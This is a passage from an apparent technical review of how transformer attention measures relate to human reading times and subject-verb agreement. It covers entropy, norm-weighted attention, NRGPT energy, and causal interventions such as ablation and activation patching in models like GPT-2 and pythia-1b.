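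Their own version predicted reading times much better. They summed normalised entropy over the 12 heads in the top layer of the smallest GPT-2, because that layer produces the vector from which the model predicts the next word. They also adjusted each attention weight for the size of the vector that the head passes on from the attended word. On Natural Stories, reading time rose by 6.87 ms per standard deviation of this measure, compared with 2.56 ms for surprisal in the same regression.

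Oh and Schuler found no reliable effect of attention entropy in the Dundee corpus, which contains the eye movements of 10 people reading 67 newspaper editorials. The estimate had the wrong sign, which they attribute to a regression that had probably not converged properly. Surprisal had an effect of 4.22 ms in that regression. A different attention measure, based on how much the weights change from one word to the next, did predict the Dundee reading times, but its effect was only 1.05 ms.

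The two corpora differ in more than reading method. Dundee has five times as many words but far fewer readers, and its editorials are harder to read than stories. Still, the entropy result did not replicate in the second corpus, so 6.87 ms should not be treated as a general estimate.

### Attention over phrases

People may remember phrases as well as individual words. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with Transformer Grammar, a model that generates a sentence together with its grammatical tree. When a phrase ends, the model compresses it into one vector, and later words can attend to that vector but not to the words inside the phrase.

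This changes what entropy measures, because in "The slogan on the posters were", the subject phrase is complete before the verb, so "were" can attend to the phrase but can't divide its attention between "slogan" and "posters". In such a model, "posters" can interfere only by altering the phrase's vector. That is closer to theories in which a distractor distorts the reader's memory of the subject's number than to theories in which two nouns compete during retrieval.

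Yoshida and colleagues trained Transformer Grammar and an ordinary transformer of the same size on 42 million tokens of newspaper text, three times each, and calculated normalised entropy in the top layer. On Natural Stories, where the average reading time was 335 ms, entropy had an effect of 2.91 ms per standard deviation in Transformer Grammar and 1.77 ms in the ordinary transformer. Each model's entropy improved the predictions even when the regression already included the other's. Transformer Grammar did better at several types of verb, while the ordinary transformer did better at possessive pronouns such as "her". Yoshida and colleagues conclude that people retrieve from two kinds of memory, one of phrases and one of words.

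Transformer Grammar has an unfair advantage in the main experiment because it receives the correct tree for each sentence. In "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was", the tree marks "the instructor" as a subject before "was" appears, which a reader cannot yet know. Results were similar in a further experiment that used several candidate trees from another grammar model, so this advantage probably doesn't fully explain the results.

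They also argue that their measure reflects interference rather than fading memory. When they added a measure of the distance between a word and the phrases it combines with, entropy still had an effect of 2.93 ms, compared with only 0.32 ms for distance. This shows that entropy is not just a substitute for this distance measure, but the remaining effect could have a cause other than interference, since nothing in the analysis varies how similar the competing phrases are.

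The *p* values in these studies also call for some caution. Yoshida and colleagues analysed 724,883 reading times, but the stories contain only about 10,000 words, and each word has a single entropy value no matter how many people read it. Their regression adjusts for differences between participants and between stories, but not between words. If a word is slow to read for a reason the baseline omits, the regression treats its dozens of readings as nearly independent evidence. The effects may be real, but *p* < .001 probably overstates how certain they are.

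### Is it only word position?

Mielczarek and Kallmeyer, in *Aggregated Transformer Attention Measures Predict Reading Times Beyond Surprisal*, used a regression that adjusted for individual words and sentences. They trained a model similar to the medium-sized GPT-2 on separate sentences from Wikipedia and tried to predict go-past times in the Provo eye-tracking corpus. Go-past time runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they move past it to the right, so it includes any rereading of earlier words.

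Raw entropy, calculated for each head and then averaged, had an effect of roughly 3 ms per standard deviation, about a third of the effect of surprisal. Averaging the attention weights before calculating entropy gave a weaker, non-significant effect. Normalised entropy had no reliable positive effect with either method.

The 3 ms effect also disappeared when they added the word's position in the sentence to the baseline. So did the effects of three other attention measures, including the average distance over which the heads attend. After correction for multiple tests, the smallest *p* value was about .21.

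Word position could confound the relationship between entropy and reading times. In a model that processes one sentence at a time, the maximum entropy is 2 bits at the fourth word and 4.3 bits at the twentieth, so raw entropy can rise through the sentence without any change in how selectively the heads attend. Anything else that slows readers later in a sentence will then look like an effect of entropy. The failure of normalised entropy to predict reading times fits this explanation.

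Mielczarek and Kallmeyer point out that position may reflect memory load. A reader at the twentieth word has more to remember than a reader at the fourth. If entropy measures that load, controlling for position removes part of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Normalising entropy also removes differences that come from the number of words in memory.

The data do not distinguish between these explanations, but the confound undermines the 3 ms figure as evidence for *attention*. If entropy predicts nothing beyond position, counting words would predict reading times equally well without a language model. The memory-load explanation also differs from interference, which concerns how similar the remembered items are rather than how much the reader has to remember.

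Position cannot explain every positive result. Oh and Schuler, like Yoshida and colleagues, included sentence position in their baselines and used normalised entropy. The length-matched relative clauses control for position better, because they hold it constant by design instead of relying on a regression to remove its effect.

### What entropy discards

Dotlačil and Takmaz ask whether entropy is the right summary of attention in the first place. Their argument starts from the step used earlier for relative attention: the logarithm of a weight *a*<sub>j</sub> is the word's score *s*<sub>j</sub> minus ln *Z*. Averaging both sides over the words, with each word counting in proportion to its weight, gives −*H* on the left and the average score minus ln *Z* on the right. Rearranged, this is

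$$\underbrace{\ln \sum_j e^{s_j}}_{\text{log-sum-exp}} = \underbrace{\sum_j a_j s_j}_{\text{expected score}} + \underbrace{H}_{\text{entropy}}$$

The identity uses natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits.

In the earlier example, "slogan" scores 3, "posters" 2 and the other four words 0. The log-sum-exp of these scores is 3.45, which is the sum of an expected score of 2.38 and an entropy of 1.07 nats. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the attention weights and the entropy unchanged, but the expected score falls to −2.62 because the words that receive attention now match the query much less well.

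Entropy measures how evenly a head distributes its attention, but not how well the attended words match the query. In cue-based retrieval theory, a poor match slows retrieval, so the expected score may be a closer counterpart to the theory's activation than entropy is.

Dotlačil and Takmaz test this with NRGPT, a transformer that applies the same layer six times. The update rule treats each application as a step towards lower *energy*, a number that they interpret as the effort of fitting a word into its context. One part of the energy comes from the feedforward network, which processes each position separately. The other part comes from attention and, for a single head and apart from scaling, equals

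$$E_{\text{attention}} = -(\text{expected score}) - H$$

The minus sign before the expected score makes sense, since a poor match raises the energy. The minus sign before entropy is awkward because more diffuse attention then lowers the energy, which should mean easier processing, whereas Ryu and Lewis associate diffuse attention with difficulty. Energy can still rise at difficult words if their expected scores fall enough to outweigh the increase in entropy.

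This happened in the relative clauses, where the energy associated with "called" in the fifth application of the layer was 55 units higher in the object relative. The lower expected score added about 51 units and the feedforward part added 9, while higher entropy subtracted 4. Energy was also higher for "the" in the object relative, although entropy at that word hardly differed between the two types of clause. Energy thus predicted both difficulties, which otherwise require surprisal and entropy together.

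However, the result for "called" does not test retrieval by the verb. Dotlačil and Takmaz use the energy at one word to predict difficulty at the next, as with surprisal. For "called", the comparison is therefore between attention from "residents" in the object relative and attention from "that" in the subject relative. These are very different words, which could account for some of the difference.

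It is also unclear whether the expected score would be useful in GPT-2, as they suggest it might be. Adding the same amount to every score in an ordinary transformer changes neither the attention weights nor the head's output, so training does not determine the overall level of the scores. A low expected score in one head might therefore mean a poor match, or it might mean nothing.

### When higher entropy predicts faster reading

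Dotlačil and Takmaz also compared the measures on Natural Stories and on the UCL corpus, which has self-paced reading and eye-tracking data for separate sentences. The table shows whether higher values of each measure went with slower or faster reading. The numbers in brackets are improvements in log-likelihood, a measure of how well the regression fits, and are comparable only within a column.

| Measure | Natural Stories, self-paced | UCL, self-paced | UCL, eye-tracking |
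|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 entropy, all layers | faster (90) | slower (18) | faster (421) |
| GPT-2 entropy, last layer | faster (38) | slower (20) | faster (167) |
| GPT-2 normalised entropy, last layer | faster (6) | slower (15) | faster (349) |
| NRGPT entropy, layer 5 | slower (2) | slower (39) | faster (82) |
| NRGPT energy, layer 5 | slower (203) | slower (28) | slower (8) |
| NRGPT energy, layer 6 | faster (6) | faster (5) | slower (386) |
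| GPT-2 surprisal | slower (561) | faster (4) | slower (153) |

If entropy measures retrieval difficulty, higher entropy should predict slower reading. In the eye-tracking data, every entropy cell shows faster reading instead. One of these cells has the largest improvement in fit in the entropy rows, 421, and would look like entropy's best result if only fit were reported. Adding GPT-2's surprisal to the regression does not change the direction of GPT-2's entropy effect in any of the three datasets. Entropy consistently has the expected effect only in the UCL self-paced reading data, where surprisal does not.

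Energy is more consistent, but less so than it first appears. The fifth layer works best for self-paced reading and the sixth for eye-tracking, and sixth-layer energy predicts *faster* self-paced reading. Fifth-layer energy has the expected sign throughout the table but the wrong sign for three eye-tracking measures outside it, including the time of the first fixation on a word.

The Natural Stories results also conflict with those of Oh and Schuler, who used the same corpus and the same layer of the same model. Dotlačil and Takmaz tested the version with weights adjusted for vector size, and it too predicted faster reading.

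One possible cause is the treatment of words split into pieces. Oh and Schuler add up the pieces' values, while Dotlačil and Takmaz average them. Adding gives a word in two pieces roughly twice the value of a whole word. Split words tend to be long and rare, which makes them slow to read anyway, and the baseline's length and frequency terms may not fully capture this. Oh and Schuler's attention measures also correlate at about .5 with word rarity, as one would expect if splitting inflated them. Yoshida and colleagues add up the values too, and also find that higher entropy goes with slower reading.

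But Oh and Schuler also model how each word's effect carries over to the following words, which Dotlačil and Takmaz do not. Repeating Oh and Schuler's analysis on unsplit words alone would show how much of the 6.87 ms depends on the tokenizer.

### A closer test of subject-verb heads

Surprisal leaves some reading difficulty for a memory measure to explain. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 368 people reading difficult sentences and compared their eye movements with 409 sets of surprisal values. Surprisal largely accounted for the extra time at a difficult word when readers then moved forward, but not for the additional time when they went back to reread. Self-paced reading and ordinary go-past time both mix these stages.

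Building memory limits into the model has not clearly helped. *Beyond Static and Linear* tested small transformers in which attention to a word weakens with distance or with the content of the words in between. Across six reading corpora, surprisal from the content-based versions fitted human reading times best, but no version was significantly better than an ordinary transformer.

In *Modelling Expectation-based and Memory-based Predictors of Human Reading Times*, Mielczarek, Bernard and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer whose heads learn from labelled grammatical relations, and found that its attention scores help predict self-paced reading times. Head4_3 learned without such labels, so the result does not directly apply to it.

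Natural Stories would allow a direct test of head4_3, because the corpus includes grammatical trees that identify the subject of each verb. Researchers could therefore restrict the analysis to verbs, use attention to target as a predictor alongside entropy, and include sentence position in the baseline. Timkey and colleagues' eye-movement data would be a useful second dataset, since the sentences include relative clauses and agreement violations. If low attention to the subject reflects a failed retrieval, it should predict rereading even after accounting for surprisal.

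## What attention weights leave out, and how to test for cause

Low attention to the subject might reflect a failed retrieval, but it might also make no difference to the model. Inferring from head4_3's lower attention to the subject that GPT-2 handles agreement worse requires assuming that a smaller weight means less information from the subject, that the subject's number is available only at the subject's own position, and that attention at the verb affects which verb form the model prefers.

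### A weight is not a contribution

Since a head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, a word with a large weight and a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, make this visible by writing the head's output as

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector that the layer receives for word *j*. *W*<sup>V</sup> and *b*<sup>V</sup> turn it into a value, and *W*<sup>O</sup> is the further matrix that the layer applies before it adds the result to the vector at word *i*. Kobayashi and colleagues measure a word's contribution by the length, or norm, of *a*<sub>ij</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>), which is the attention weight times the length of *f*(*x*<sub>j</sub>). Oh and Schuler rescale these lengths to sum to 1, which gives norm-weighted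 attention:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert}{\sum_m a_{im}\,\lVert f(x_m)\rVert}$$

Suppose a head at "were" distributes its attention as follows:

| | The | slogan | on | the | posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | .50 | .20 | .05 | .05 | .20 |
| Length of *f*(*x*) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Weight × length | .05 | .40 | .05 | .05 | .20 |
| Norm-weighted attention | .07 | .53 | .07 | .07 | .27 |

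The opening "The" has by far the largest attention weight, and the two nouns tie. The subject clearly ranks first when tokens are compared by their contributions instead. Attention to target then rises from .20 to .53 and relative attention from .50 to .67, while entropy hardly changes, falling from 1.86 to 1.77 bits.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested how much this matters in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. Vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 in the head where they varied most. The token that separates two passages gets a lot of attention but contributes little, because its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −.06, so the weights on nouns are not misleading in this way.

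However, among ordinary words, rarer ones had longer vectors (a rank correlation of .75), while attention weights were unrelated to frequency. A rare distractor could therefore contribute more than a common one with the same attention weight.

For the slogan sentences in GPT-2, much of the problem disappears. The vector at "slogan" is the same in all four versions, and so is its *f*(*x*). If its weight falls by 10%, its contribution to the head's output shrinks by exactly 10%. The comparison between the two nouns is also safe. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their norm-weighted attention gives

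$$\ln\frac{c_{vs}}{c_{vn}} = \ln\frac{a_{vs}}{a_{vn}} + \ln\frac{\lVert f(x_s)\rVert}{\lVert f(x_n)\rVert}$$

The last term depends on which noun is the distractor but not on the verb, so it cancels in the interaction between distractor and verb. That interaction is therefore the same with or without norm weighting. For entropy, norm weighting can change the interaction, because entropy depends on the lengths of all the words' vectors.

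A vector's length also leaves out its direction. A long vector can affect the choice of verb only if it differs between singular and plural subjects in a way that later layers use. In pythia-1b, the output of the most important agreement head has 256 dimensions before the final matrix. Yao and colleagues trained a search procedure to find a single dimension that encodes grammatical number. Exchanging that dimension between sentences with singular and plural subjects shifted the model's verb preference 71% of the way to the opposite preference, about as far as exchanging the head's whole output (68%). Exchanging the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect, so most of what this head gathers from the subject is irrelevant to agreement, however much it adds to the vector's length.

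The exact figure for one dimension deserves some caution. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that the same search procedure gave unstable results on unfamiliar words and constructions. Yao and colleagues tested their dimension on new sentence pairs, but those pairs came from the same template.

### The subject's number can be at another word

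By the middle layers, earlier heads have copied information between positions, so a head can get the subject's number without attending to the subject.

Yao and colleagues give direct evidence of this. They used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", which differ only in the subject's number, and swapped what the most important head received from one position at a time. At the end of training, swapping the information from the preposition had about half the effect of swapping that from the subject (.184 against .380). "Near" has no number of its own, so earlier parts of the model must have copied the subject's number there. This route developed late, as the preposition had only about an eighth of the subject's effect at step 18,000 of 143,000.

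Attention to target would count attention on "near" as a miss, even though it helps the model choose the right verb. A researcher could also mistake attention to "posters" for interference if "posters" contains information about "slogan". But the position of the second noun had an effect of only .016 in this head, so that risk seems small there.

*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* reports an even clearer case in Gemma 2B. The head with the largest effect on agreement, in layer 13, attends broadly over the sentence, while a head in layer 17 focuses on the subject noun but has a smaller effect. A researcher who chose a head by its attention to the subject would pick the less important one. Norm weighting wouldn't help, because the study's attention maps already account for the size of the value vectors. The layer 13 head may have a larger effect partly because, by the middle layers,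 "that" and the verb of the relative clause also carry information about the subject's number.

This matters less for head4_3, which comes after only three or four layers of mixing. If a head in the upper half of a model pays little attention to the subject, that is weak evidence that it lacks information about the subject's number.

### GPT-2 predicts the verb one word earlier

Attention from the verb comes too late to affect the verb's surprisal, which depends on what GPT-2 computes at the last noun. Up to that noun, the four slogan sentences have only two distinct beginnings, "The slogan on the poster" and "The slogan on the posters", so every query, key and attention weight is identical in the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. An attention measure at the last noun can therefore show an effect of the distractor's number, but not an interaction between the distractor and the verb.

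Surprisal can show that interaction, because the model assigns probabilities to both verbs from the same beginning. Putting the definition of surprisal into the formula for the interaction gives

$$\log_2\frac{P(\text{was}\mid\text{posters})}{P(\text{were}\mid\text{posters})} - \log_2\frac{P(\text{was}\mid\text{poster})}{P(\text{were}\mid\text{poster})}$$

where "posters" and "poster" stand for the two beginnings. The interaction in surprisal is simply the amount by which the plural distractor shifts the odds between the two verbs.

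This may explain why a matching distractor in the GPT-2 experiment changed surprisal in ungrammatical sentences but not in grammatical ones. Suppose that after "poster" the probability of "was" is .0220 and that of "were" is .0004, roughly the averages that von der Malsburg and Padó found for grammatical and ungrammatical verbs. If "posters" makes "were" eight times as probable, its probability rises to .0032 and its surprisal falls by 3 bits. Even if all the added probability came from "was", the probability of "was" would fall only to .0192, and its surprisal would rise by just 0.2 bits.

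A shift in the odds thus shows up almost entirely in the less probable verb. The distractor may still have changed the model's preference in grammatical sentences, even though the measured effect there is near zero. Explaining that near-zero effect requires no special theory of how interference affects reading.

Ryu and Lewis still have a good reason to measure attention at the verb. In cue-based retrieval, there is no plural cue to match until "were" appears, and only the query at the verb can differ between "was" and "were".

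That supports a claim about how the verb finds its subject, but not that the model handles agreement worse. Attention at the verb can help the model predict only later words. Knowing that the subject is "slogan" makes "designed" a better guess than "fired", and a match in number between verb and noun may help the head find the subject.

### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers had already argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output, but in recurrent networks rather than transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks with a single attention layer that were trained to classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence followed from another.

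Jain and Wallace tested two main conditions that should hold if attention explains a prediction. First, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. In their networks, the correlation was usually weak. Second, different weights should lead to a different prediction. They shuffled the weights, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction nearly the same. They often found such weights, and concluded that attention does not show why a model made its prediction.

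Wiegreffe and Pinter replied later that year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly to the second premise. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text and kept the rest of the network fixed, although the network had learned both together. Finding odd weights that work for one text does not produce a model that attends this way. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so an alternative does not refute the original.

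"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. On some of the datasets, a network with equal weights on every word did about as well as one with learned attention, so learned attention was unnecessary there. Training whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights also worked to some extent. But the original weights were more useful than these alternatives in a simpler network that processed each word separately, so learned attention did contain information about which words mattered.

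The two papers also differ over what an explanation should do. Jain and Wallace wanted attention weights to reveal the true reason for an output, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted a plausible account as an explanation for some purposes. A claim about how GPT-2 computes agreement should meet Jain and Wallace's stricter standard.

Neither set of results applies directly to head4_3, which is one of 144 heads and affects the output only indirectly. The reply shows that attention weights can be informative. But a weight can indicate a word's importance without causing the prediction, and telling the two apart requires an intervention.

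### Three ways to intervene on a head

In *ablation*, a researcher removes a head by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many sentences. The average is usually better, since a zero output may put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one sentence, saves the head's output, and substitutes it for the head's output on a minimally different sentence. If the head carries the subject's number, inserting its output from "The keys to the cabinet" into "The key to the cabinet" should make "are" more probable.

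*Editing the attention pattern* changes the weights but not the value vectors. It is the most direct test of a claim about attention, because the other two methods change everything the head passes on.

Yao and colleagues turn ablation and patching into percentages. They start from the agreement gap *G*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the correct verb and that of the incorrect one:

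$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{patched}}}{G - G_{\text{opposite}}}$$

*G*<sub>opposite</sub> is the gap when the model actually processes the sentence with the opposite subject, scored for the same verb as before. It is therefore negative in a model that gets agreement right. For the most important head in pythia-1b, the results were:

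| | Agreement gap | In terms of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | +3.48 | correct verb 32 times as probable |
| Head replaced by its average | +1.15 | correct verb 3.2 times as probable |
| Head's output from the opposite sentence | −1.25 | incorrect verb 3.5 times as probable |

Since *G*<sub>opposite</sub> is −3.48, the head is 67% necessary and 68% sufficient. Changing only this head reverses the model's preference on average, though not as strongly as changing the subject would.

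### What the interventions found for agreement

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) is the most relevant causal study of GPT-2, and it gives little reason to expect a single agreement head there. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues used the same small GPT-2 as Ryu and Lewis. They built 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, including "The mother behind the cars", and set each head to the value it would have had if the subject had the opposite grammatical number.

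The effects showed no consistent pattern. Positive and negative effects were about equally common in most structures, and in most cases they added up to nearly zero. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the effects may be noise.

When Finlayson and colleagues set heads to zero instead, one head in the bottom layer had a strong effect in every structure. But this head always attends to the second word of the prompt, so in most of their structures it attends to the subject only because the subject comes second. The top layers also had a consistent effect, spread over many heads. None of the heads that Finlayson and colleagues single out is among the four that Ryu and Lewis identified.

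Swapping may have had no effect because it replaced only the head's attention weights. A head that attends equally to "key" and "keys" would be unaffected by such a swap, even if it passes on the number of whichever noun is there. Swapping the head's whole output would reveal whether it does. Finlayson and colleagues' description fits either procedure, so their result is better evidence against a head that changes its attention with the subject's number than against one that transmits the number.

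Their results for neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, were much clearer. When the verb directly followed its subject, the effect of the top neurons kept growing towards the last layer. When anything stood between them, even a single adverb, the effect peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero in the last layer. GPT-2 therefore seems to have different mechanisms for adjacent and separated subjects. This complicates choosing a subject-verb head from ordinary text, where many subjects stand right before their verbs.

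Later studies that swapped whole outputs in other models did find important heads. In Gemma 2B, the broadly attending head in layer 13 writes the subject's number along one direction, and a single neuron in the same layer reads it. The neuron promotes words such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and "is" and "has" when it is negative. The direction found in English also steered the choice of Spanish verbs, as happened in Gemma 2 2B. The intervention changed the verb's number but left the other likely next words mostly the same.

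Yao and colleagues reduced the agreement mechanism in pythia-1b to one attention head and 18 neurons. Ten of the neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject. The head carries the subject's grammatical number to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons adjust the verb's probability, some of them in the wrong direction. The circuit was 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. On 80 sentences adapted from Wikipedia and not used to find the circuit, it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient.

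The circuit failed when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". One of the three sets of sentences that Ryu and Lewis used has an adverb in that position ("apparently were"), so even a well-tested circuit may not cover all the sentences in an interference experiment.

How much a single head matters also depends on the training run. In ten versions of pythia-410m with different random starting points, the leading head's score at the end of training ranged from 32% to 88%, where the score is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency. Some models concentrate agreement in one head and others do not, so it is hard to predict what a test of head4_3 would find.

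Even within one model, searching for a circuit can produce different results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of different frequencies and three separate samples of sentences for each condition. The circuits kept between 89.5% and 93.8% of the full model's accuracy on average, depending on the model. But circuits from two samples for the same condition overlapped about as little as circuits for common and rare nouns. Differences between two published circuits may therefore come from the choice of sentences rather than from the grammar.

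A wider search suggests that agreement involves more than a few parts of a model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied units, the individual entries in layers' output vectors, in seven models. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they found the 1% of units that responded most and set them to zero. Accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 when they zeroed random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma 3. These figures are averages over all the phenomena, so they don't measure the effect on subject-verb agreement alone.

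In the same study, different kinds of agreement, including agreement between a pronoun and its noun, shared 15% to 23% of their top units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. It is therefore plausible that some of the same components process "were" and "themselves". This strengthens the case for also testing head4_3 on reflexive pronouns, for which Ryu and Lewis found no interference in attention.

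Different grammatical links can use different heads. Kumon and Yanaka patched pythia-1b on sentences such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where "who" is the object of a later verb. The important heads were in layers 7 and 9, whereas the agreement head that Yao and colleagues found in the same model is in layer 13. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the components they had identified, the model judged the grammaticality of sentences more accurately. Amplification is a useful addition to ablation, which can lower accuracy simply by damaging the model.

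### Changing attention and measuring surprisal

In their 2022 talk, Ryu and Lewis proposed manipulating attention patterns directly to see whether surprisal changes. To affect the surprisal of "were", the edit has to be at "posters", preferably in a head chosen by patching. Head4_3 is a natural choice for an edit at "were", but the experiment then has to measure the surprisal of a later word.

The simplest edit moves some weight, δ, from the subject to the distractor and leaves the other weights alone. This changes the head's output by

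$$\delta\,\big[f(x_n) - f(x_s)\big]$$

The effect therefore depends on how the two nouns' vectors *differ*. Suppose that, for each unit of attention, a plural noun adds 1 to a number signal, a singular noun subtracts 1, and other words add nothing. Moving .24 of the attention from the subject to the distractor then has these results:

| Beginning of sentence | Attention to subject | Attention to distractor | Number signal |
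|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan on the poster | .64 | .23 | −.87 (singular) |
| The same, after the edit | .40 | .47 | −.87 (singular) |
| The slogan on the posters | .64 | .23 | −.41 (singular, but weaker) |
| The same, after the edit | .40 | .47 | +.07 (slightly plural) |

With "poster", attention to target drops by more than a third, but the number signal stays the same because both nouns are singular. A head can therefore attend less to the subject without harming agreement. Before the edits, both sentences have identical attention weights, yet "posters" cuts the singular signal in half. A distractor can interfere just by being plural, even if it draws no extra attention.

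Real value vectors are not this tidy, but the example shows why attention to target alone can't show whether the model handles agreement worse. To test the effect of attention separately, a researcher could process "The slogan on the posters" with the attention weights from "The slogan on the poster", which has the same number of words. This keeps the weights within the range that the head normally produces. If the odds of "were" fall back towards their level after "poster", the change in attention caused at least part of the interference. If they barely move, the interference probably comes from the plural noun's value vector or from other heads.

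The odds of "was" versus "were" are a better outcome measure for this test than the surprisal of either verb, because surprisal can change for reasons other than number. Finlayson and colleagues found, for example, that adding an adverb before the verb makes both the correct and the incorrect form more probable. Gidi and colleagues similarly found, when comparing languages, that patching a head can raise the score of a verb form even in languages where the verb never changes with its subject. They therefore also measured the contrast between two competing forms in languages that have them, and found that languages with agreement resembled each other more on this measure.

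The experiment also needs two comparisons. Moving the same amount of weight from "slogan" to "on" would show whether the effect is specific to the distractor, and repeating the edit in other heads would show whether it is specific to the chosen head. A null result for one head would be hard to interpret, because other heads can carry the same information. In pythia-1b, a second head has a score of 14%, and in Gemma 2B, one head in layer 17 works against the correct verb, so it makes sense to edit such heads together as well as separately.

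Yao and colleagues run a similar experiment, in which they exchange the information that a head receives from a single word. They leave the attention weights unchanged, so their result shows that the link from the subject carries number, but it doesn't show that the amount of attention on the subject matters. Their sentence pairs also differ only in the subject. Patching between "The slogan on the poster" and "The slogan on the posters" would show which heads pass on the distractor's number, and those are the heads whose attention is worth editing.
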